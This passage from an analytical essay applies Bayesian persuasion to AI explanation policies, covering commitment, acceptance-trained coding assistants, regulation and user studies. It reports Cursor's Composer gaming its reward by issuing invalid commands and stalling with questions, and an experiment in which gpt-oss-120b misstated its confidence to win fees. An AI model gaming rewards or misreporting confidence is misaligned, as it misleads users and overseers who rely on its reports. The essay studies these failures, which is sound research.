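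Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, find that hidden tests can leave the sender worse off. In their model, he commits to one public test and may then run others in secret. He loses nothing if the receiver can only accept or reject, because she already accepts after a good result and is sure she should reject after a bad one.

This changes when the user has a third option. Suppose she can reject a tool, adopt it for some tasks or adopt it fully, and these choices are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the vendor. She prefers partial adoption once she thinks the tool is at least 1/3 likely to be good, and full adoption at 2/3. If fewer than a third of tools are good, the vendor's best public test leaves her estimate of that probability at either 0 or 1/3. But when her estimate is 1/3, the vendor would like to run a conclusive test in secret and publish the result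 only if it is favourable. A user who sees no second result therefore suspects that the vendor ran the test and hid a bad result.

Dai and colleagues show that if she is uncertain enough about how many extra tests the vendor can run, the vendor does worse in every equilibrium than it would with full commitment. If she knows the number, the vendor can reassure her by running that many meaningless tests and publishing them all.

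Kamenica and Gentzkow consider medical research an especially clear case of commitment. Yet of 4,209 trials whose sponsors owed results to the Food and Drug Administration in 2018 and 2019, only 40.9% reported within the required year. Outsiders can learn from a public register that a trial exists, but evidently they can't count on seeing its results on time.

Whether commitment helps users depends on whether they can check the designer's claims. When they can't, a designer without commitment tells them nothing, so commitment can only add information. When they can, and they are sceptical of vague claims, a designer without commitment has to reveal the clear cases, and commitment lets the designer pool them with doubtful ones. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested these opposite predictions in a laboratory. Their subjects reacted to commitment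 broadly as the theory predicts, although not all matched its numerical predictions. A user of an AI tool should therefore be wary of a vendor who offers a binding explanation policy in place of claims she can verify.

### A policy that binds only some of the time

A designer may have a real policy that isn't always applied. Staff might override it, or a language model writing the explanations might not follow its instructions every time. *Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment* (Min, 2021) and *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) study senders whose commitment binds only with some probability.

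Suppose the policy in the running example binds in a share *x* of cases, chosen at random. In the rest, the system shows the strong explanation regardless of its confidence. The user cannot tell which kind of case she is looking at.

The budget argument for the cutoff also settles how large *x* must be. A case in which the policy fails has an average confidence of 0.5, so it adds an average deficit of 0.2 to the strong explanation. The cases in which the policy binds have to cover this. They supply the most surplus if the official cutoff is 0.7, when only clear cases get the strong explanation, and the surplus is then 0.045 per case. The user therefore accepts the strong explanation only if

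0.045x ≥ 0.2(1 − x), or x ≥ 0.2/0.245 ≈ 0.816.

The policy must bind in about 82% of cases, because a single failure offsets the surplus from more than four cases in which it held.

If the policy binds more often than that, the designer can spend the spare surplus on borderline cases and lower the official cutoff.

| Policy binds in | Best official cutoff | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of cases | 0.40 | 60% |
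| 95% | 0.44 | 58% |
| 90% | 0.49 | 56% |
| 85% | 0.56 | 52% |
| 81.6% | 0.70 | 43% |
| Less than 81.6% | None works | 0% |

Rare failures reduce acceptance only slightly. If the policy fails in 1% of cases, acceptance is still 59.7%. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) studies whether results that assume full commitment also hold when commitment is almost full, by examining what happens as the chance of secret manipulation shrinks to zero.

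At the other end of the table, acceptance drops from 43% to zero. Just above the limit, 100 cases include about 24 clear ones that get the strong explanation under the policy and 18 that get it because the policy failed. Together they average exactly 0.7. With slightly more failures, the average falls below 0.7, and the designer can't correct this with a stricter policy because raising the cutoff further would exclude clear cases. Lipnowski and colleagues show that such sudden drops can also occur in their general model.

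They also show that a receiver can benefit when the sender finds it easier to influence the report. In this example, though, the user gains nothing at any value of *x*. The official cutoff rises as the policy weakens, so the designer is stricter whenever the policy binds, but the cases where it doesn't bind cancel the benefit.

Failures to follow the policy do damage only in cases below the cutoff. Overriding it at a confidence of 0.9 does no harm, because the strong explanation was due anyway. An earlier draft by Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2019) lets the chance of influence depend on the state, and finds that a sender addressing the public especially wants his report to be safe from influence when the state is bad. A designer who wants users to believe the strong explanation should therefore put the most effort into ensuring that doubtful cases get the weak one.

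These calculations assume that the user knows how often the policy binds. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, drop that assumption. In their model, a trusted certifier gives her a sample of past recommendations along with what turned out to be true. She needs to know only how often each kind of recommendation is right overall, not which ones followed the policy.

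But a sample can reassure her only if the designer makes the strong explanation more accurate than her 70% threshold requires. If it is right exactly 70% of the time, about half of all samples will show a lower figure. If it is right 75% of the time, a sample of 300 strong explanations will typically give an estimate two standard errors above her threshold. For a policy that always binds, reaching 75% means raising the cutoff to 0.5. Acceptance then falls to 50%, and the user gains 0.025 per case.

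The certifier must be certain that the sample comes from the same system users will get, and that the designer could not tamper with it. Zhang and Li assume both. They also assume that the policy is already installed, and don't show that a designer would choose to install it.

### Commitment and randomization

The prosecutor's best policy requires him to choose some innocent defendants at random and to be able to commit. Kamenica and Lin (2025) prove in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that when there are finitely many states and actions, commitment makes the sender better off if and only if randomization makes a committed sender better off, except in coincidental cases.

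Suppose a system reports ten equally common levels of confidence, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and the user's threshold for accepting is 0.72. If the designer gives the strong explanation to the top five levels, their average confidence is 0.75 and the user accepts half of all cases. Adding all of the next level, 0.45, would lower the average to 0.70, and she would no longer accept these cases.

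The designer can add part of it, as in the earlier example with five levels. Counting one case at each level, the top five have a surplus of 0.15, and a case at 0.45 would use 0.27. So the designer can give the strong explanation to 0.15/0.27, or about 56%, of the cases at 0.45, and acceptance rises to 55.6%.

That improvement was possible because the designer was tempted to deviate from the policy by showing the strong explanation at 0.45, and the user had some slack, since she strictly preferred to accept at an average of 0.75. Whenever both conditions hold, the designer can do better by deviating occasionally. So if a best policy gives the user slack after every explanation, the designer can't be tempted to deviate from it. The designer would then follow the policy even without being committed to it, so commitment has no value.

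Without randomizing, the designer can sort ten levels into groups in only finitely many ways, and it would take a coincidence for any of them to leave the user exactly indifferent. So a best policy without randomization normally leaves slack and needs no commitment. A threshold of exactly 0.70 is an exception, because the top six levels average exactly 0.70. The designer then has no need to randomize, but is still tempted to show the strong explanation in the other four.

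When confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, the designer can always lower the cutoff until no slack remains, which happens at 0.4 in the running example. Randomization then adds nothing, and the entire 60% acceptance rate depends on commitment. Kamenica and Lin confirm that commitment can be valuable in such settings even though randomization never is.

The theorem also doesn't show how much commitment is worth. With ten levels and a threshold of 0.72, a designer who may not randomize loses 5.6 percentage points of acceptance, and one who can't commit loses all 55.6. With a thousand levels, randomization would affect at most one level, or 0.1% of cases, but commitment would matter just as much. Kamenica and Lin construct examples in which commitment is worth a great deal and randomization almost nothing, and others in which the reverse is true.

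Their main application is grading. They call a scheme unfair if it gives different grades to students who are the same in every respect that matters to the school or the employer. A school can in effect randomize grades by letting them depend on something irrelevant. They conclude that if a school gains from binding itself to a grading policy, such as a limit on average grades, the scheme it would most like to commit to is almost always unfair.

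The AI designer with ten levels is in the same position. Recommendations for two patients could both have a confidence of 0.45, but one would get the strong explanation and the other the weak one because of, say, the last digit of a record number. An auditor who could see the confidence scores would notice this. But banning such unequal treatment would hurt the designer only slightly, and the cases at 0.55 and 0.65 would still be pooled with the clear ones.

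Kamenica and Lin also ask how often commitment has no value. If the receiver has two actions and both sides' preferences are drawn at random, this happens in at least a quarter of cases, and the share approaches a quarter as the number of states grows. With many states, in almost all of these cases the sender can get his favourite action in every state just by asking for it. The receiver is willing to follow each of the two possible requests about half the time, and so is willing to follow both about a quarter of the time.

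A designer rewarded only for acceptance is a special case because they always want the user to accept. Kamenica and Lin show that, for senders who care only about the action taken, commitment is normally valuable unless saying nothing is already the best policy. In the running example, this exception applies to users with a threshold of 0.5 or lower, who accept every recommendation without an explanation.

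## Whether AI makers want acceptance and can bind themselves

The most direct evidence that makers want acceptance comes from coding assistants. A developer accepts a suggestion by pressing a key, so the maker can count acceptances and train on them. There is less evidence for medical and lending tools.

### Acceptance as a training target

Cursor is a code editor whose Tab feature predicts a developer's next change and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, write that the company tries to keep the accept rate high, and they explain how it trains the model on what users accept and reject. In their simplified version, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one she rejects and gets nothing for staying silent. If she accepts with probability *a*, showing the suggestion earns on average

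0.75a − 0.25(1 − a) = a − 0.25,

so the model learns to show suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the code is right. A developer can read the code before she accepts it, so the two probably go together most of the time, but a wrong suggestion that gets past her earns the same 0.75 as a right one.

Cursor has less reason to push for acceptance than the designer in the theory, who loses nothing when the user rejects. Its new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28% higher accept rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, developers accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

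But a penalty for rejections does little to discourage pooling. In the running example, a designer with Cursor's reward would say nothing for cases below 0.4, instead of giving a weak explanation, and would still pool all the cases above 0.4. With the error-prone user described earlier, the best cutoff would rise only from about 0.54 to about 0.57.

Cursor is probably not the only assistant that does this. GitHub Copilot, an older assistant, skipped suggestions that scored below 15% on a small statistical model. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score estimated how likely the user was to accept the suggestion.

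Makers can also raise acceptance without improving the advice. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) describes a deployed assistant whose developers varied the timing of its suggestions. Users accepted 4.9% of suggestions shown without a delay, 15.4% with a fixed delay and 18.6% when the delay adapted to their behaviour. The three phases were not a randomised comparison, so something other than timing may explain part of the rise.

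By March 2026 Cursor was training Composer, its model for longer tasks, in a similar way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes turning users' responses into rewards. Compared with the old model, 2.28% more of the new model's edits stayed in the codebase, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Whether an edit survives is a better sign that it was right than whether the user accepted it at first.

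The training also had side effects. Cursor threw out examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor corrected both problems. Jackson and colleagues argue that tricks like these are hard to get away with when real users need the work done. That seems right for tricks that get in the user's way, but users willingly accept advice that comes with a pooled explanation, so pooling would look like an improvement until the bad edits began to disappear from the codebase.

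### What makers earn and what they risk

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, charges mainly for use. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from business customers who pay based on usage. This pricing directly rewards use rather than acceptance. A customer pays for an answer even if she rejects it, and she may then pay for a second attempt. But people who reject most of a tool's advice will eventually stop asking for it, so Anthropic still has some interest in acceptance.

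The same customers can leave easily, because many of their contracts let them cut back or stop with little or no notice. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that some companies have begun to question their AI bills, and cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 firms in which 40% reported cost savings below 10%. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to users' dislike of three of its models.

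Professional buyers can therefore punish a tool that is visibly poor. Pooling is harder to see, but a buyer that measured its savings would find that a tool with a cutoff of 0.4 saves it nothing. According to Kahn, Anthropic is also trying to move business customers to non-cancellable multi-year deals with a minimum spend. Such deals weaken the threat of leaving and also the reward for extra use, at least until the customer has used up the minimum.

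Some AI makers have legal duties to people other than their shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. This allows the company to give up some acceptance, but it doesn't determine how Claude should express doubt.

Liability could have a larger effect. Suppose the designer earns a fee of 1 for each acceptance and must pay *D* to a third party, such as an injured patient, whenever the user accepts wrong advice. An accepted case with confidence *p* is then worth 1 − *D*(1 − *p*) to the designer on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 1 − 1/*D*.

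| Payment for each wrong acceptance | Lowest confidence at which the designer wants acceptance | Best cutoff | User's gain per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fee | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1.67 fees | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 fees | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| 3.33 fees | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.045 |

The payment does not change the cutoff until it exceeds 1.67 fees. From 1.67 fees upward, the designer no longer needs to promise anything, because showing the strong explanation below the cutoff would lose money. At 3.33 fees, the designer wants exactly what the user wants.

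A serious medical error can cost far more than a software fee, so a vendor that had to pay for such errors might be more cautious than its users. But the clinician makes the final decision, and she or her employer may bear most of the cost.

### The Confidence Game

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) use a model and an experiment to study whether an AI system would misstate its confidence if acceptance were rewarded. They point out that this can happen without anyone intending it, since earlier research found that tuning AI models on human feedback can make them manipulative and sycophantic.

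In the game, a user faces two tasks in sequence. She can do each task herself, which always works and leaves her with 0.50 after her effort, or pay an AI agent 0.10 to try it. Success is worth 1, so she does best to delegate if the agent's chance of success is at least 0.60, her acceptance threshold. The agent knows its chance of success, which is 0.85 on an easy task and 0.15 on a hard one, and it reports one of these two figures.

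Honest agents always report the true figure, while strategic agents report whatever earns them the most in fees. Agents also differ in ability, meaning how many of their tasks are easy for them. The user doesn't know which kind of agent she has. Unless she delegates, she doesn't see whether it would have succeeded.

Honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck for any failure after a report of 0.85, because 15% of such tasks fail anyway. A strategic agent with a hard task could therefore report 0.85, collect the fee and keep its reputation for honesty.

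In the second round there is no reputation left to protect, so a strategic agent reports 0.85 whenever that wins the task. The user's decision then depends on the same budget of surpluses and deficits that sets the designer's cutoff. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half of all agents are honest. Out of 100 tasks:

- 50 are easy, and the agents report 0.85 for all of them. Each has a surplus of 0.25 over her threshold, or 12.5 in total.
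- 50 are hard, and strategic agents report 0.85 for their 25. Each has a deficit of 0.45, or 11.25 in total.

The surplus covers the deficit, so she delegates whenever the agent reports 0.85. If only 30% of agents were honest, the deficit would be 15.75 and she would do everything herself.

In the first round the agent also has to consider the next fee. If its reputation would survive a failure, it claims 0.85 on every hard task. If a single failure would end the user's trust, a bluff earns the first fee but loses the second with probability 0.85. The agent then bluffs on every hard task if the first round counts for more than about 46% of its total pay, and on some of them otherwise. It can't give up bluffing entirely, because the user would then go back to blaming failures on bad luck, and a bluff would no longer put the second fee at risk.

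Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They told it the true chance of success, how it would be rewarded and how much the user trusted it, and they varied the level of trust and the weight of each round. In 3,999 valid answers, the model reported 0.85 on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. Because it was given the true figure each time, poor self-assessment cannot explain why it reported 0.85 on hard tasks.

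However, the prompt also told the model that it was a strategic agent and should maximize its pay. The experiment therefore shows that the model will often misreport when given that goal, not that it will do so on its own initiative. The rate also depends on the prompt's wording. Arghal and colleagues report rates from 56% to 86% across five versions, and their main result uses the version with the lowest rate. In 16 situations where the theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed on 72% of them. It seems to have underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

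The model also answered real mathematics questions, for which it had to judge its own chances. It answered each one twice, once plainly and once as a player in the game.

| | Asked plainly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Correct answers | 73% | 67% |
| Correct when stated confidence was 90% or more | 87% | 74% |
| Gap in confidence between right and wrong answers | 29 points | 14 points |

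Overconfidence rose from about 10 points to 19. Most of the increase came from the drop in accuracy, which Arghal and colleagues cannot explain, and less of it from higher stated confidence. The last row matters more to a user, because it shows that stated confidence became much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

They then calculated how much worse off a user would be under the 56% rule than with an honest agent. A user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of the potential gains from delegation. Lost information accounts for 71% of that loss. Once hard tasks carry the same report as easy ones, even a user who knows exactly how often the agent bluffs can't tell which tasks are which. The rest, about 20% of the potential gains, comes from taking the reports literally, and she could recover it by discounting them.

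More capable agents reduce the loss but don't eliminate it. If every agent is strategic, the literal-minded user is worse off than with no agent unless at least 64% of agents have high ability. Even if all agents have high ability, she loses 36% of the potential gains.

This model has no commitment, so it shows what commitment would have to prevent. In a single round of 100 tasks, half of them easy, strategic agents without commitment would report 0.85 every time. Only half the tasks would succeed, so the user would delegate none of them. A designer who could commit would limit the bluffs to about 28 of the 50 hard tasks (12.5/0.45), or 56%, which is coincidentally also the language model's rate. The user would then delegate 78% of tasks and gain nothing.

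A commitment that serves the designer therefore only has to prevent bluffs on the other 44% of hard tasks. The user gains from delegating only if the commitment is stricter.

### Fixing the version

A maker could promise not to change the system. This is the closest software comes to full commitment, because it settles how the system will explain each case before the case arises. But users also have to know what the fixed system does, and the promise has to cover more than the model. Arghal and colleagues warn that a provider could give a model standing instructions, hidden from users, that change how it reports its confidence.

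Frequent updates undo this kind of promise. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours. Suppose the tool in the running example followed the same schedule, and one version a day gave the strong explanation in every case. That version would handle about 21% of the day's cases if traffic were even, so the policy would bind in only about 79%. A policy that fails in this way has to bind in at least 82% of cases, so users who couldn't tell the versions apart would stop accepting anything.

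A frozen model also doesn't stay equally accurate. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), a study with an industry partner, found that the suggestions developers accepted tended to come from older versions of their editor. The study's interpretation is that the model suits newer code less well. The wording of the strong explanation could stay the same for years while the advice behind it got worse.

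### Publishing accuracy by confidence level

A maker could publish how often the system is right at each level of confidence instead of promising a policy. Outsiders could check this claim against results, but the figures help the user only if she can tell which one applies to her case. If the maker of the tool in the running example published accuracy for each tenth of the confidence scale, she still wouldn't know whether the strong explanation in front of her stood for 0.45 or 0.95. She would learn more from accuracy figures for each explanation, which would show that the strong one is right 70% of the time and the weak one 20%.

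Even a single accuracy figure can help people choose between tools. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants chose from pools of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Those who saw each system's accuracy avoided many of the poor ones, although they did not use AI more often overall. Erlei and colleagues also warn that makers generally have a reason to publish favourable figures and hide the others.

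An update can immediately make published figures wrong. Suppose a maker starts with a cutoff of 0.5 and truthfully reports that strong explanations are right 75% of the time. An update then lowers the cutoff to 0.3, and the accuracy of strong explanations drops to 65%. A user with a threshold of 0.7 who relies on the old figure keeps accepting. Acceptance rises from 50% to 70% of cases, and her average result per case goes from a gain of 0.025 to a loss of 0.035.

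The maker could prevent this by publishing new figures for each version. A busy service collects data quickly (Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day), but the data mostly shows what users accepted, and finding out what was right can take much longer.

### Auditing how often strong explanations appear

An outside auditor could count strong explanations without waiting for results. Such a count would supply the weaker commitment that Lin and Liu study, which fixes only the total for each message. A random sample of 400 cases would be enough to estimate a share of 60% to within about 5 percentage points.

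After an update, a rise in the share of cases given the strong explanation could mean either a lower cutoff or a better model. To tell which, the auditor would need the system's confidence scores or a record of which cases it got right. If the maker updates often, each version would also need its own count, because an average over several versions could hide one that gave the strong explanation to every case.

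### Medical-device labelling

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a medical device is misbranded in the United States if its labelling is false or misleading in any respect, and omitting material facts can make it misleading. This restricts the maker's claims more than a rule that only forbids false statements. The loan tool that never mentions time in the current job would comply with such a rule, but a medical tool with a similar omission might violate the Act. However, labelling usually describes a device's overall performance, not the reliability of each on-screen explanation.

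A maker generally needs a new review for an update that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Act also lets the Food and Drug Administration approve a plan for future changes, which the maker can carry out without further review. Such a plan commits the maker to a way of changing the system, but it would restrain pooling only if it covered how the system explains its confidence. Decision-support software that meets the agency's four conditions is not a device, so these rules don't apply to it.

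### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for lending, hiring and medicine. Article 13 requires their makers to supply instructions that cover accuracy and help customers interpret the output, and Article 15 requires them to declare accuracy figures in those instructions. Regulators will therefore have claims they can check, much like published accuracy. Neither article requires the system to show its confidence in each case, though a regulator could argue that a customer can't properly interpret a pooled explanation.

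Most of this does not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change to 27 July 2026.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market by then (Article 50) | 2 December 2026 |
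| High-risk rules for stand-alone uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The two Article 50 duties don't cover confidence. A coding assistant would normally not count as high-risk, so the other duties may never apply to it.

Under the Act, a high-risk system that is on the market before the rules apply stays exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This gives the maker of an older tool a reason to leave it alone or keep changes small, and a change to the cutoff for strong explanations might not count as significant. Once a system has passed its assessment, Article 43 requires a new assessment after any substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, changes that the maker specified in advance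 are exempt from this requirement.

The European Parliament and Council also created something close to the commitment in the theory. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, can order a company to keep data and give access to its systems, and can appoint independent auditors. If a company under investigation offers commitments that would bring it into line with the Act, the office can make them binding and must publish the decision. A company that breaks them faces fines, and daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover until it complies.

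A maker could in principle bind itself to an explanation policy this way, and users could read the terms. But the procedure starts only when the office suspects a violation, so a maker can't volunteer for it. It mainly covers systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and it excludes medical devices. The office can reopen the case if the facts behind its decision change materially. A new model that makes the old cutoff meaningless could count as such a change.

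## How people respond to explanations of right, wrong and doubtful advice

Even a binding explanation policy restrains the designer only if users draw the right conclusions from what they see. The pooling result assumes they do, but in experiments many people err, and in both directions.

### What a rational user would do

Suppose a tool's advice is right in a share *a* of cases. Convincing explanations come with a share *r* of the right advice and a share *w* of the wrong advice. By Bayes's rule, a user who sees a convincing explanation should believe that the advice is right with probability

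ar / (ar + (1 − a)w).

If a tool is right 73% of the time, and writes convincing explanations for 90% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice, a user who sees a convincing explanation should be 80% confident that the advice is right. If the tool explains right and wrong advice equally convincingly, her confidence should stay at 73%. She may still learn from what the explanation points out, but she should not trust the advice more because the explanation sounds good.

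A rational user also never does worse on average with an explanation than without one, since she could always ignore it. But she can do worse when the advice is wrong. Suppose someone gets 62% of diagnoses right by herself, whether or not the tool is right, and then starts following the tool every time. Her accuracy rises by 38 points where the tool is right and falls by 62 points where it is wrong. If the tool is right 73% of the time, she still gains 11 points overall. So people who do worse with explanations when the AI is wrong aren't necessarily reasoning badly.

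### The AI transparency paradox

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, found that explanations help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong, which they call the "AI transparency paradox". In their study, 257 medical students in China each worked through 15 exam cases with five possible answers. For each case, students divided 100% among the answers, saw advice from ChatGPT-4o, and then divided 100% again. They earned more the closer their figures came to the truth.

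Researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four groups. The AI gave either a single recommendation or percentages, such as 70% for one diagnosis and 30% for another, with or without a short explanation. Its advice was right in 73% of cases. The students had got 62% right in an earlier test without AI.

The table shows the average probability that students finally put on the right answer, which Khanna and colleagues call diagnostic accuracy.

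| | No explanation | Explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (73% of cases) | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong (27% of cases) | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |
| All cases | 67.9% | 71.2% | +3.3 points |

The net effect is positive, as it would be for rational users. The only group that lost on average was students with above-median skill and below-median confidence, and their 0.7-point loss is well within the margin of error.

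Explanations did the most harm when students started with the right diagnosis and then got wrong advice. These students ended with the right answer 21% of the time if the AI explained its advice and 36% of the time if it didn't. Explanations helped almost as much when students started with a wrong diagnosis and the AI was right, raising the share of right final answers from 75% to 88%.

The size of the loss, 4.9 points, is uncertain because each student got wrong advice in only four cases. *AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated draft by Khanna, Wang and colleagues about the same 3,855 decisions, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6.

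### Did the students trust the AI too much?

Khanna and colleagues calculate how accurate the AI would have to be to justify each change in a person's belief. Suppose a student thinks a diagnosis is 30% likely and the AI then recommends it. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other answers, she should raise her estimate to 82%. If she raises it to 91%, she is acting as if the AI were right 86% of the time.

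With explanations, students acted as if the AI were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Without explanations, the figures were 83.9% and 75.8%. Weighted by how often the AI was right, these average about 86% with explanations and 82% without, while its true accuracy was 73%. Students therefore overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 13 points with explanations and about 9 points without them.

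A large change of belief can be justified, though. A student who recognizes that the AI's reasoning is sound has good grounds to trust that piece of advice more than the AI's average record would warrant.

Calibration is a better test. Khanna and colleagues measure a student's confidence as the sum of the squares of her five probabilities, which is 1 for complete certainty and 0.2 for an even split. For a calibrated person, this measure equals, on average, the probability she puts on the right answer. These students were much too sure of their final answers in both conditions. With explanations, their confidence averaged 0.91, but they put an average probability of 0.71 on the right answer. Without explanations, the figures were 0.88 and 0.68. Explanations raised both by about the same amount, so the gap stayed at 0.20.

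This overconfidence cost them money. Under the payment rule for final answers, these averages work out to 1.51 yuan per case with explanations and 1.48 without, out of a possible 2. Someone with no medical knowledge who always put 73% on the AI's answer and split the rest evenly would have earned 1.55.

Khanna and colleagues also argue that explanations make people worse at telling good advice from bad, because explanations increased belief changes more after wrong advice than after right advice. This evidence is weaker, because wrong advice more often contradicts what a student already thinks, which leaves more room for her belief to change. With explanations, students trusted right advice 9.0 points more than wrong advice, measured by implied accuracy. Without explanations, the difference was 8.1 points.

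### Advice given as probabilities

Percentages might be expected to warn people about doubtful advice. When the AI was wrong, students put the following probabilities on the right answer:

| | No explanation | Explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 10.4% | 7.3% | −3.1 points |
| Percentages | 18.2% | 11.6% | −6.6 points |

Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations do more harm when the AI expresses uncertainty, perhaps because a persuasive explanation makes an uncertain recommendation sound certain. But the two losses have standard errors of more than 2 points each, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Students who saw percentages also coped better with wrong advice than those who saw a single recommendation, even with an explanation, but they did slightly worse when the AI was right. Over all cases, explanations added 2.6 points with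 percentages and 4.0 with a single recommendation.

In this experiment, the AI's confidence barely separated its good advice from its bad. Khanna and colleagues consider a rule under which the AI would explain only advice above an 85% confidence threshold. That would cover 52% of cases, and the AI was right in 74.4% of them, compared with about 72% of the rest. The students still saw explanations that sound much the same whether the advice is good or bad, as they would if a designer had deliberately pooled clear cases with borderline ones.

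Khanna and colleagues estimate that the confidence rule would raise the net benefit of explanations from 3.3 points to 4.4. They assume people would react to each explanation as before. A rational user who knew the rule would treat a missing explanation as a warning, so the rule would work like a cutoff policy.

### Explaining the verdict or the uncertainty

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison of pooled and separated explanations. In the study, 208 people judged an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, either using each verdict or choosing to do more research.

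One group got explanations of the verdict. For example, the AI rejected a claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build, and explained that the claim came from a misrepresented quote. Another group got explanations of the uncertainty, which identified the passages in the evidence that raised or lowered the system's certainty. The third group got only a restatement of the verdict and the certainty score.

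| Share who used the AI's verdict | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 58% | 52% | 54% |
| AI right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| AI wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| High certainty | 66% | 58% | 64% |
| Low certainty | 50% | 46% | 44% |

People used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, and certain verdicts more often than uncertain ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The group that had the uncertainty explained to them showed the narrowest gap between their use of certain and uncertain verdicts, 12 points, although that may also be due to chance. Their gap should have been the widest if the explanations had helped them tell clear cases from doubtful ones.

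However, this experiment never fully pooled the cases. Every participant saw the certainty score as a number and could open the two documents behind the verdict, so, like the user in the garbling argument, they didn't depend on the explanation. Warren and colleagues also chose the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were right no more often than low-certainty ones. Participants couldn't know this, so it was reasonable to follow the score, but doing so didn't make them more accurate.

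The sample was large enough to detect medium-sized effects, but a difference of a few points, about the size Khanna and colleagues found, could have gone undetected. Participants also received a flat £4.50, so using a wrong verdict didn't reduce their pay.

### Less checking, same acceptance

The explanations led people to check less. Without explanations, 83% of participants opened all the evidence documents, compared with 57% of those who got explanations of the verdict and 55% of those who got explanations of the uncertainty. The people who checked less did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts, although less checking would normally help a designer who pools doubtful cases with clear ones.

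Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift of attention among hospital staff in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*. Sixteen people, mostly ward managers, reviewed six suggested changes to a shift plan with explanations and six without, while eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked. The explanations were as short as "reduction of overstaffing". With explanations, the typical share of time spent on the AI's advice rose from 19% to 24%, while the share spent on the schedule itself fell from 71% to 64%.

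Participants accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without. With only 16 people, the study could easily have missed a change of half a suggestion in either direction. Rollwagen and colleagues also did not establish which suggestions should have been accepted, so we can't tell from their result whether the explanations led to better decisions.

Another part of the study tested whether staff could read uncertainty. The tool forecast how much care patients would need each day, with a shaded band that was wider on less certain days. Staff were poor at picking out the days with the most certain forecasts, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7 when the band appeared, but they were about as good as before at finding the days that needed action.

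So a tool can display its confidence and still fall short of full disclosure. This supports Dreyfuss and Hoong's argument for using a few simple categories, provided that whoever sets the boundaries between them wants to help.

### Detail and tone

Designers can also change the wording of an explanation without changing the advice. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, showed 304 people AI answers that varied in detail and tone. Some answers gave one fact and one source, and others gave several facts and sources, plus statistics. The tone was hesitant ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly"). Participants rated factual claims and statements of opinion before and after reading the answers.

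Detailed answers in a neutral tone changed beliefs the most. Emphatic answers also moved people towards the AI's position, but fewer people changed sides. A designer who wants acceptance should therefore probably make the strong explanation detailed and calm.

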